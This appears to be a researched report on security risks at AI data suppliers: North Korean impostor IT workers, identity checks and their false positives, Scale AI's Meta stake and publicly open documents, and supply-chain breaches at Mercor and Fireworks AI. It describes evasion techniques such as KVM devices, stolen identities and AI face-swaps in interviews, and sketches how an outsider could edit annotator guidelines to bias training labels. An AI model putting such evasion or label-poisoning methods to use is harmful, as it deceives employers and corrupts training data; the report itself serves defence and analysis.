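North Korea uses thousands of remote IT workers to earn money that sanctions would otherwise block. The government takes an estimated 85 to 90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

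A worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to these workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The security company Nisos investigated one group that checked that the Social Security numbers were valid, then created new email and LinkedIn accounts under the real people's names. Other workers pay Americans to lend their identities, appear on camera, or take a drug test.

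Once hired, the worker needs to appear to be in the United States. The employer ships a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper, or facilitator, keeps it running. A home that holds several such machines is called a laptop farm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes one that Matthew Knoot ran in Nashville. Companies sent laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real person whose identity had been stolen. Knoot logged on and installed remote desktop software, which let a North Korean in China appear to work from Nashville.

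Other facilitators attach a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) device to the laptop. The device sends the screen image to the worker and the worker's keystrokes to the laptop over the internet, so the laptop does not need a remote desktop program that the employer's security software could detect.

The wages go to an account that a facilitator controls, often in a shell company's name, and then overseas. Some workers receive cryptocurrency instead. Greig (2026) reported in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians in October 2026 whom it accuses of laundering such payments.

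The FBI says the workers almost always take data too, because most of them have to record their screens to account for their working day. Extortion is much rarer. The security company Mandiant found it in "a very small percentage of cases", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Some dismissed workers threatened to leak files unless their former employer paid a bonus or their last month's salary.

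### What the prosecutions establish

In the largest American case, Christina Chapman kept more than 90 laptops at home. The figures below for Chapman come from NBC News and Michigan Public (2025). The figures for Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who ran a network of laptop farms, come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The rest come from the department's announcements about Didenko, Knoot and Erick Prince.

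| Defendant | Sentence | Companies affected | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Over 8 years (July 2025) | Over 300 | Over $17 million |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 5 years (2026) | 40 | Forfeited over $1.4 million |
| Kejia Wang | 9 years (April 2026) | Over 100, with Zhenxing Wang | Over $5 million |
| Zhenxing Wang | 7 years 8 months (April 2026) | Same scheme | Same scheme |
| Erick Prince | 18 months (May 2026) | Over 64 | Over $943,000 |
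| Matthew Knoot | 18 months (May 2026) | At least 4 | Over $250,000 |

These schemes, excluding Didenko's, brought in about $23 million over several years. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year for all such schemes. If that is roughly right, the courts have dealt with a small part of the total. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in a single year, 220% more than the year before.

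Employers lose more than the wages. Knoot's victims spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid the workers.

*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, which fits the FBI's observation that the groups now spread their laptops over more farms so that they lose less in any one raid. Prosecutors also indicted two Americans on charges, not yet tested in court, of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

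Guilty pleas and seized laptops are strong evidence of what the facilitators did, but they show less about the workers, many of whom remain abroad and out of prosecutors' reach. The cases also overrepresent schemes that leave hardware in an American house, because someone who rents an annotation account and logs in from their own computer leaves no such hardware for the FBI to find.

### Chatbots in the interview and on the job

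Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Of their activity, 61% was building the parts of websites and apps that users see, and 26% was other programming. Anthropic concluded that they seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) adds that such workers used to need years of training, which limited how many North Korea could send out, and that chatbots have removed that limit.

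Anthropic could study only the accounts it had identified. Workers who program well without help would be less likely to be among them, so its findings may not hold for the whole workforce. But other companies have also seen heavy use of AI. Facilitators use it to test whether an application will pass automated screening, according to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025). One group applied to more than 1,000 companies in three months, using AI to write résumés, supply answers during live interviews and swap faces on video calls. That account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, as summarized in *1,000 Companies in 3 Months* (2026) by Proof, which sells identity verification.

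### State-linked workers at AI data suppliers

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state-linked worker inside a supplier of annotations or RL environments. The closest report is Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), in which multiple unnamed sources said Mercor employees suspected that North Koreans had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks and work for it. Mercor's staff were well placed to notice such workers, but their suspicion has not been publicly confirmed.

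Forbes reported a fraud at Mercor with no known link to any state. A manager on the company's Anthropic account had recruited two family members as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that the manager's father did most of a project that called for PhD-level computer science. Mercor said it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. Forbes's sources said Anthropic didn't know about the fraud. Identity checks would not have helped, because the father's identity was presumably genuine and the manager committing the fraud was also choosing the experts.

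The Wang case includes a confirmed theft. In early 2024 an overseas member of the group took files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained export-controlled military technical data. The contractor is not known to sell training data.

North Korean workers have also been linked to account renting, but the documented cases are on general freelance sites. Security Alliance, a group that tracks these workers, found them recruiting people on Upwork and Freelancer to hand over verified accounts or install remote-access software. The FBI says North Koreans increasingly win a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries, to do the work. A supplier that finds a Nigerian freelancer behind an American account therefore can't rule out a North Korean employer. But the difference in pay can explain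 most account renting, so a rented account is very weak evidence of a state's involvement.

The rest is inference from the wider market for contractors. Annotation work is probably easier to get than an ordinary job, because sign-up is largely automated and workers may not need to receive a company laptop. Workers could also get in through subcontractors. Prince's firm supplied "certified" IT workers to American companies, knowing that the workers were overseas and using false identities, and the FBI calls contract work a common route (FBI (2025)). But a North Korean IT worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, far more than video labeling pays, so expert programming tasks or work on RL environments would be more attractive.

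Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* reports that the workers' main motive is revenue. A worker who wants to keep being paid has good reason to deliver acceptable data. At an AI data supplier, leaked screen recordings and chatbot-written labels would therefore be more likely than a deliberate backdoor, although the workers answer to a government that could give them other orders.

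### What identity checks can catch

A document check can expose a clumsy forgery. Two employees at one company submitted Chinese identity cards with different details, but identical damage in photographs of the backs showed that they were the same physical card. The security company Huntress discovered this only in a later investigation, after the cards had passed onboarding, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026).

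A background check confirms that a person with a given name and number exists, so someone using a stolen identity can pass it. In 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 ran one on an applicant who also completed four video interviews and matched the photo on file. The applicant was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a stock photo altered with AI, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). Account renting is even harder to catch this way, because the account holder can supply a genuine document and their own face.

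Applicants have to show their face in a live video interview, but software can now replace it during the call. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea's Fraudulent IT Schemes* reports that the FBI has suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt a generated image. This test will probably become less useful as the software improves, and it is useless against a real person standing in for the applicant. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a woman with no technical skills whom a North Korean group recruited as a "caller", someone who speaks English well enough to attend interviews and client meetings while others do the work. This is one researcher's account, but the FBI also reports that workers pay people to interview for them.

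Device and location records can reveal signs of fraud after the interview. Huntress found remote-control hardware listed in logs of the USB devices connected to employees' laptops. In another case, it examined six months of records for three employees who said they were Chinese. They connected through VPNs and proxies, and their activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, Seoul and Tokyo and 8 a.m. in Beijing. The hour alone is therefore weak evidence of where they were. It would be even weaker evidence on annotation platforms, since many let people work when they like. These platforms also can't read USB logs on computers they don't manage.

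A platform can most easily catch a rented account during the work, by asking for a new photo and comparing it with the original. Suppose it does this at a random 2% of logins, and the account's holder is never there to help. The chance of at least one check in 100 logins is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the holder answers half of the checks in time, the chance of catching the renter falls to about 63%. The checks must be unpredictable so that the holder can't plan to be present for them.

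Repeating identity checks after hiring also catches cases where someone other than the interviewed candidate takes the job. Bojan Simic, who runs the identity verification company Hypr, told Fortune (2025) that an engineer who arrived for onboarding at Hypr was not the person it had interviewed. A location check placed the engineer in Spain instead of Poland. Simic also believes that even a little extra friction sends many North Korean applicants to easier targets (Fortune (2025)). He sells such checks, and if he is right, they protect one company partly by shifting the risk to others.

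Some impostors will get through, so it matters what a new account can open. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* that Material Security, which sells email and file protection, found suspected North Koreans reaching onboarding at companies where any new account could read sensitive files.

### The cost to honest workers

The FBI warns that aggressive measures carry an unusually high risk of false positives. This is because impostors are rare. If a supplier has 50,000 annotators, 100 of whom work for North Korea, a check that flags 90% of those 100 and 2% of everyone else would flag 90 impostors and 998 honest people. About 92% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest people.

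The FBI recommends combining several signals, none of which is reliable alone. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, applying it to the flagged accounts would leave 81 North Koreans and about 20 honest people. But the mistakes often aren't independent. In July 2026 the United States and ten other countries published the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which lists warning signs for online platforms. They include several accounts sharing an internet address, frequent changes to contact or bank details, and payment to an account in another name. A refugee who shares a flat, moves often and uses a relative's bank account could show all three.

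Refugees may also lack a passport or other papers, so a stricter document check can exclude them before they do any work. Ukrainians may come under added suspicion because North Korean workers sometimes pose as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war. Blocking names that impostors have used can hurt the people whose identities they stole.

Annotators have little protection when a platform makes a mistake. AlgorithmWatch reported that one Outlier annotator in India had worked for about three days and was waiting for $20 to $30 when the company suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach. The annotator asked for an explanation but got no proper answer and no pay. A supplier could reduce this harm if it had a person review each suspension, explained the reason to the annotator and paid for work it had already accepted.

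Face checks also require suppliers to hold data that people can't change if it leaks. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that a breach exposed this kind of data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A supplier can limit the risk by deleting images it no longer needs, but repeated checks require it to keep something to compare new photos with for as long as the annotator works there.

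## Scale AI in 2025: Meta's stake and the exposed documents

A supplier that verifies every annotator's identity can still expose its customers through its owners or how it stores documents. Both problems became public at Scale AI in June 2025.

On June 12, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, according to Fortune (2025). Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to join Meta's new "superintelligence" team and took a few employees with him, but stayed on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cites unnamed people who put the price at around $15 billion, while Meta recorded $13.79 billion of what it paid as an investment in Scale's shares.

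Meta had been a Scale customer since 2019, and its spokesperson said the two companies would do more work together on training data. Meta now also owned part of Scale and employed one of its directors, while competing with most of Scale's other large customers.

### How customers reacted

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Unnamed sources gave these figures to Reuters, whose report appears in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). The table shows what the press reported about four customers in the week after the announcement.

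| Customer | Reported reaction | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to move its key contracts elsewhere | Unnamed sources; Google declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Unnamed sources; Microsoft declined to comment |
| xAI | Looking to leave | One unnamed source; xAI did not respond |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | An OpenAI spokesperson |

OpenAI is the only company that confirmed its reaction, and it did not blame Meta. Its spokesperson said that Scale had supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialized expertise (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had pulled back months earlier. But right after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated that the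 company would keep working with Scale. The deal may have sped up a departure that had already begun.

Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, according to three of Reuters' sources. But it had planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, so that search doesn't explain why it wanted to leave within days. Two sources said the structure of labeling contracts would let it leave quickly.

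Scale's competitors spoke on the record about a rush of new business. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, said demand had "tripled overnight". Manu Sharma of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had an interest in making Scale's loss of customers look large.

### What a part-owner could learn

Five of Reuters' sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans. An owner could learn a good deal about these from the supplier's everyday paperwork, without a copy of a competitor's model.

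Prompts show what a developer wants its model to do. If a developer orders 5,000 recordings of people interrupting a voice assistant, it is probably building an assistant that can handle interruptions. The model's answers to those prompts show how far along the work is. Rubrics are even more useful to a competitor, which could train its own model with them and skip what may have been months of trial and error.

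A project list can be informative even to someone who never opens the items on it. For example, a list might show that a developer's medical project grew from 20 annotators to 400 between January and March, that all the new annotators are nurses, and that the work ends in June. A competitor could infer the product, its intended users and its approximate release date. It could also infer that the developer had been short of medical training data.

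A release date is worthless to competitors once the product is out, but a good set of expert problems stays useful to them for as long as the problems are hard for their own models. The amount of data is also large. Reuters reported that one annotation could cost as much as $100, so Google's $200 million would have bought at least two million annotations if Google had spent it all on them.

The people who moved from Scale to Meta also took what they remembered. As chief executive, Wang presumably knew at least in outline what Scale's largest customers were buying. Restricting access to Scale's computer systems could not remove that knowledge, and a customer that left Scale in June could protect only its future plans. There is no public evidence that Meta obtained a competitor's material through Scale, but outsiders would probably not find out if a former Scale employee had mentioned some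 of it in a meeting.

### Which assurances customers could check

Scale responded on June 18. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025), general counsel Lauren Lennon and Alex Levinson promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Droege repeated on July 1 that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

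A structural protection limits what someone is able to do, whereas a promise works only if people keep it. Customers had some of each.

| Protection | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's shares carry no votes | Structural | Doesn't limit what Meta can learn |
| Scale runs its business separately from Meta | Structural, but reversible | The companies still work together on data |
| Scale isolates each customer's data in its systems | Structural, if true | Customers can't see it from outside |
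| Scale gives Meta no confidential information | Promise | A customer would rarely notice a breach |
| Wang withdraws from board matters that pose a conflict | Promise | Somebody has to spot the conflict in time |

The best-supported claim is that Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes. Meta told investors in its report for the second quarter of 2025 that it held a non-voting minority of Scale's shares and did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. A listed company can face legal penalties for a false statement in such a report. But "significant influence" is an accounting term for the power to affect how a company is run, and a shareholder without it may still receive information.

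Wang's seat on Scale's board weakened the protection further. Meta's shares carried no votes, but the person leading its AI work was a Scale director, and directors normally see much more of a company's business than shareholders do. Lennon and Levinson wrote that Wang would take no part in daily management or customer operations, would have to keep Scale's information confidential, and would follow rules on stepping aside when interests conflicted. These are ordinary safeguards for an outside director, and they work best when conflicts are occasional. Much of Scale's business at the time was work for Meta's competitors, so almost any discussion of its largest accounts could have created a conflict.

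Meta also had a financial reason to respect the promises. It owned about 49% of Scale, so a scandal that cut Scale's value by $1 billion would have cost Meta about $490 million. That reason weakened as competitors left, because Scale then had less of their business to lose. Meta was also under pressure to catch up with those competitors after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April.

Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the competing supplier Turing, told Reuters that neutrality had become "essential" for AI labs. He was promoting his own company, but the argument is sound. A supplier is neutral if neither it nor its owners would gain from using one customer's secrets against another. Neutrality improves security by removing a motive for misuse, though the supplier's staff can still open the same files. It is also less durable than a technical control such as encryption, because the owners can sell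 the supplier in a week, after customers have handed over their secrets.

### The open Google Docs

In late June 2025, within days of Scale's assurances, Business Insider reported that it had been able to read 85 Google Docs, thousands of pages in all, about Scale's work for large AI developers. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them.

At least seven of the exposed documents were instruction manuals Google had marked confidential. They described the weaknesses Google saw in Bard, its chatbot at the time, and how annotators should help correct them. Other files concerned Project Xylophone, in which annotators worked on the conversational skills of xAI's model. They included about 700 prompts, on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. Confidential training documents from Meta were also exposed. Other files contained annotators' private email addresses and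 the names of some whom Scale suspected of cheating.

The open files are stronger evidence than the reports about customers' intentions, because the reporters opened them themselves. Contractors told the reporters that Scale routinely shared work this way, and 85 open files are too many for an isolated slip. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so the Bard manuals were probably of little use to a competitor by June 2025, but they were still open more than a year after the renaming.

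The address of a Google Doc contains a random code that is too long to guess, but people may pass the link on in a chat group or a forwarded email, or paste it into another document that is itself open. If 1,000 annotators have a link and each has a 0.1% chance of passing it to an outsider during a project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Requiring annotators to sign in with an approved account would prevent a stranger with the link from seeing the document, although an annotator could still copy the text.

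An outsider with write access could also corrupt the labels, though Business Insider did not report that anyone had tampered with a manual. For example, an outsider could change one line of the instructions so that annotators preferred answers recommending a certain product. Honest annotators would follow the new rule and agree with one another, so a majority vote would confirm the error, and an annotator who ignored the rule would look careless. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, so the supplier could find the change later if it checked them.

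The annotators' details were also useful for phishing. Someone who knows a worker's email address, project and standing with Scale can convincingly pose as a supervisor by email and ask for their password.

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. This disrupted work because contractors could no longer open some of the instructions they needed. Open links had been an easy way to share documents with a workforce of at least 240,000 contractors, many of whom stay on a project only briefly. Without them, Scale would have to grant and remove access for each person.

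Business Insider found no sign that anyone had stolen data through the links. But people can open a public document without signing in, so the press cannot establish who read these files, and Scale may not be able to either.

Scale's customers had reacted within days to the risk that Meta, as an owner, might misuse their secrets, but some of those secrets were already open to people with no connection to Scale. Before the lockdown, an employee of any competitor could have read Google's manuals or Meta's documents with a forwarded link. Scale had promised on June 18 that it kept each customer's data isolated, and it held several well-known security certificates.

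### Layoffs and the lawsuit against Mercor

About a month after the Meta deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce. In an internal memo that CNBC obtained, Droege blamed the cuts on "excessive bureaucracy" and on expanding too quickly in generative AI, and said the reorganization would help win back customers that had slowed their work with Scale. The memo is better evidence of the withdrawals than June's anonymous reports, because Droege had little reason to tell employees that customers were holding back if they weren't. In it, he didn't name the customers or give their reasons.

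On September 3, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former head of engagement management who had joined Mercor a month earlier. The complaint alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents about customer strategy and other confidential matters to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). It also alleges that Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale. Some of the documents concerned Scale's strategies for a large customer, and Ling allegedly shared them with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale called the files a "roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale", according to Eslinger's *AI Co. Sues Rival, Ex-Exec Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025). It asked the court for damages, the return of the documents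 and an order barring Mercor from using them.

Mercor said that Ling had told it about old documents in a personal Google Drive, but that it had never opened them. TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* reports that Mercor had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy the files. The two companies therefore seem to agree that Scale documents ended up in Ling's personal storage, but to disagree about whether Mercor wanted or used them. A complaint gives only one side's account, and Scale had a commercial motive to pursue a competitor that was winning business from its customers. An unnamed person told Metz, for example, that OpenAI was relying increasingly on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

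The alleged copying is a different problem from the open links because Ling, as an executive, could presumably open such files legitimately. Disabling public links does not stop employees from copying files they need for their work. A company can block uploads to personal storage or trigger an alert when someone downloads a hundred documents in a short time, but these measures work less well against someone who copies a few files a week.

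The customers whose business these documents describe are not parties to the lawsuit. A supplier's plan for winning more work from a developer probably includes what that developer wants to buy next. If so, the documents that left Scale would have contained the developer's plans as well as Scale's, and the developer might have learned of this from the news.

### Scale in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Scale named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. Scale's business in AI applications for companies was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In October, Scale announced an office in Dubai's financial district (Combs, 2026, *Scale AI establishes Dubai office*).

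Scale had about 1,500 employees at the time of the Meta deal. A 14% cut would have left about 1,290, and Faisal estimates that it had roughly 1,300 in mid-2026, so its full-time staff barely changed in the year after the layoffs. Scale was aiming for revenue of more than $1 billion in 2026, compared with $870 million in 2024. Losing AI developers' business therefore seems to have hurt Scale without crippling it. These figures don't show how much of that business it kept, because Scale doesn't publish its revenue by customer.

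It is unclear which customers left Scale. Faisal writes that several clients "paused" their business after the deal, which fits Droege's account of customers slowing down rather than leaving. That could explain why Google and OpenAI still appear among Scale's customers, though they may instead have left and come back.

The new strategy makes Meta's stake less of a problem, because Meta doesn't compete with hospitals or law firms. But Scale's recent customers include the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher, which have to protect patients' and clients' secrets. A confidential file open to anyone with the link would be at least as serious for them as it was for Google.

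## The 2026 breach at Mercor

Scale left its customers' documents open to anyone with a link. Nine months later, an intruder stole data from Mercor, which had picked up work from developers leaving Scale. The intruder got in through LiteLLM, a free tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

LiteLLM's developers used another tool, Trivy, to scan their code for security flaws. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The group then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. The malicious versions went online on March 24, 2026, and PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later, according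 to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Some press reports wrongly give the date as March 27.

Forty minutes was long enough for the malware to spread because many computers fetch the newest version of a package automatically. LiteLLM gets nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. That averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes, though some would be of older, safe versions. The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Companies were safe if they had "pinned" LiteLLM, which means setting their systems to install one exact earlier version.

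Removing the package from PyPI did not cancel the stolen credentials. According to research by the security company Wiz, described in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), TeamPCP tests which stolen keys still work and starts exploring the victim's cloud accounts within a day. At Mercor, the attackers reportedly began with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that links a company's machines in a private network.

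The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers. Mercor wrote that it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but by its own dates the intruder may have had access for almost a week.

### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

On March 30, the extortion gang Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's data for sale on Telegram (ClaimDepot, 2026, *Mercor Data Breach*). Mercor confirmed a security incident the next day and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Its spokesperson would not say whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at Wiz believe the gang had begun working with TeamPCP (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including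 OpenAI*).

Mercor (2026) published its findings on June 25, after an investigation with outside experts. The table compares them with the gang's claims.

| Subject | What the attackers claimed | What Mercor has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume | About 4 terabytes | An intruder downloaded data; Mercor gave no volume |
| Workers | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents | Sensitive data of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
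| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing |
| Customers | Customer data | A "very limited" effect on customer information |
| Employees | Employee data | No effect |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Genuine samples would show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. The claimed volume has varied. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the gang's website claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Plaintiffs suing over the breach also cite four terabytes, but they took the breakdown of that figure from public reports, so their lawsuits don't independently confirm it.

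Mercor has not published the number of people affected. One lawsuit proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. That is about 0.8% of five million, so the plaintiffs' figure and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be right.

### What workers lost

Mercor collects a lot of information about each worker because it automates much of its hiring. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, describes a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent, followed by an identity check, a background check and a tax form. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, the company also held facial biometric data, bank details and screenshots from Insightful, a program that monitored workers' own computers. The firm alleges that the intruder took all these kinds of data.

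A long interview recording and a copy of the same person's passport would help an impostor pass identity checks elsewhere. Mercor says it has no evidence of fraudulent use, and it offered affected workers 24 months of credit monitoring. The monitoring may detect a loan in a worker's name but not an annotator account opened using the worker's face.

The screenshots could harm people who never dealt with Mercor. Plaintiffs in Texas allege that Insightful captured workers' screens at random, and that the screenshots included other companies' source code, medical data and privileged attorney-client messages. A screenshot taken during annotation would presumably also show the task, so a customer's prompts could leak from Mercor even if the customer kept every file on its own systems. Mercor has not publicly confirmed that the intruder took any screenshots.

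### Why a method may be worth more than the data

Customers mainly feared that the intruder had learned how they train their models. The Next Web, drawing on a report by Wired, lists labeling protocols, training strategies and criteria for selecting data among the secrets that may have leaked. Rubrics may have leaked too.

Mercor says the effect on customers was very limited because many of them work on their own platforms. This is plausible for finished labels, which may never reach Mercor's servers, but instructions to annotators are harder to keep on a customer's platform. TechInformed reports that Mercor's help pages name Slack, Airtable and Notion as project tools. Any of these could hold guidelines or a manager's answers to annotators' questions.

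A competitor can buy data much like the leaked data, often cheaply. According to Contrary Research, for example, the first version of Mercor's own benchmark, APEX, contained 200 professional tasks with an average of 29 scoring criteria each, and about 100 experts helped develop it. If each task took ten hours to write and check, the experts' wages at Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour would come to $170,000, a very small sum for a large AI developer.

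Finding out which tasks and criteria improve a model is much harder. Suppose a developer tries eight sets of labeling instructions, each of which costs $500,000 and takes three weeks to test, and only the last one works. A competitor that obtains the last set saves the $3.5 million and 21 weeks spent on the seven failures. It can then apply the instructions to its own model's answers, whereas stolen preference data consists of another model's answers and may correct mistakes that the competitor's model doesn't make. Copying a method is also harder to prove than copying problems, because a model trained on stolen problems may repeat them word for word.

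The data can still be worth more when only a few people can produce it, as with problems from a small field of medicine. A method may not work without details the supplier never received, such as how the developer mixed the new data with the rest. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has used material from the breach.

### The lawsuits

Workers began suing Mercor on April 1, the day after it confirmed the incident. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California, whose claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract. One plaintiff, Lisa Gill, alleges that Mercor failed to use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or watch for suspicious activity, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The Texas plaintiffs are also suing the company behind LiteLLM and Delve, the firm LiteLLM used to get its security certificates, which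 are now disputed. By late April there were at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*.

Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. No settlement or ruling on the merits seems to have been reported, so the claims about Mercor's security remain unproven.

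Many of the workers may never get a hearing in court. According to ClaimsHero, Mercor's worker agreement requires arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. ClaimsHero is recruiting workers to bring arbitration claims and earns a share of any money they recover. If judges enforce the arbitration clause, the class actions could end early, and the public would probably learn less about how the intruder got in and what was on the servers.

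The payments may also be too small to change a supplier's behavior. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which people typically received $1 to $5 each. At $5 each, 40,000 people would receive a total of $200,000. Biometric data could push the amount much higher, but even $1,000 each would total $40 million, roughly what Mercor kept every five weeks in the first half of 2026 after paying its contractors.

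### Mercor's business after the breach

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Anthropic made no public comment in the first days. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss, and nothing public suggests that it has returned. But Mercor announced in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab.

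Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its revenue averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026, based on figures The Information found in the company's financial documents, but by June, three months after the breach, sales were running at $167 million a month or more. Investors had valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks at twice that valuation. Mercor later raised $750 million at $20 billion.

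Mercor's growth suggests that a single customer, even one as large as Meta, has limited power to punish a supplier while demand is rising. If Meta had provided 15% of Mercor's revenue, the other customers would have had to spend about 18% more to replace it, and Mercor's revenue was growing much faster than that. The breach might still have slowed that growth, and customers may have privately demanded lower prices or stricter contracts. Mercor says it has since begun auditing the outside software it uses, changing its credentials regularly and monitoring its systems around the clock, but it doesn't say whether customers insisted on any of this.

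Together, the customers have far more power, since makers of foundation models provide about 91% of Mercor's revenue. But the first developer to leave may delay its own training while its competitors continue. It also has to explain its plans to a replacement supplier, which gives one more company access to its secrets.

Scale's customers seem to have reacted more strongly to Meta's investment than Mercor's customers did to the theft. One possible reason is that a supplier can repair its security after a breach, whereas a competitor's stake creates a lasting conflict of interest. OpenAI and Google had also already been moving away from Scale, which may explain some of the difference. These explanations are hard to separate with only two cases and most of the contracts secret.

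### The breach at Fireworks AI

In October 2026 an attack on another supplier, Fireworks AI, exposed information belonging to several of its customers. Fireworks mainly runs AI models for other companies, while Mercor sells human work for training them, but both companies hold customers' data and credentials.

Fireworks found on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It later said that the attacker had reached datasets, stored secrets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks:

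| Customer | What the attacker reached | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Data from drivers' licenses | Fireworks' valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it |
| Cursor | Records of coding agents' work, with more credentials inside | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks |
| Notion | Transcripts of chats with Notion AI | Data exposed in the Fireworks incident |

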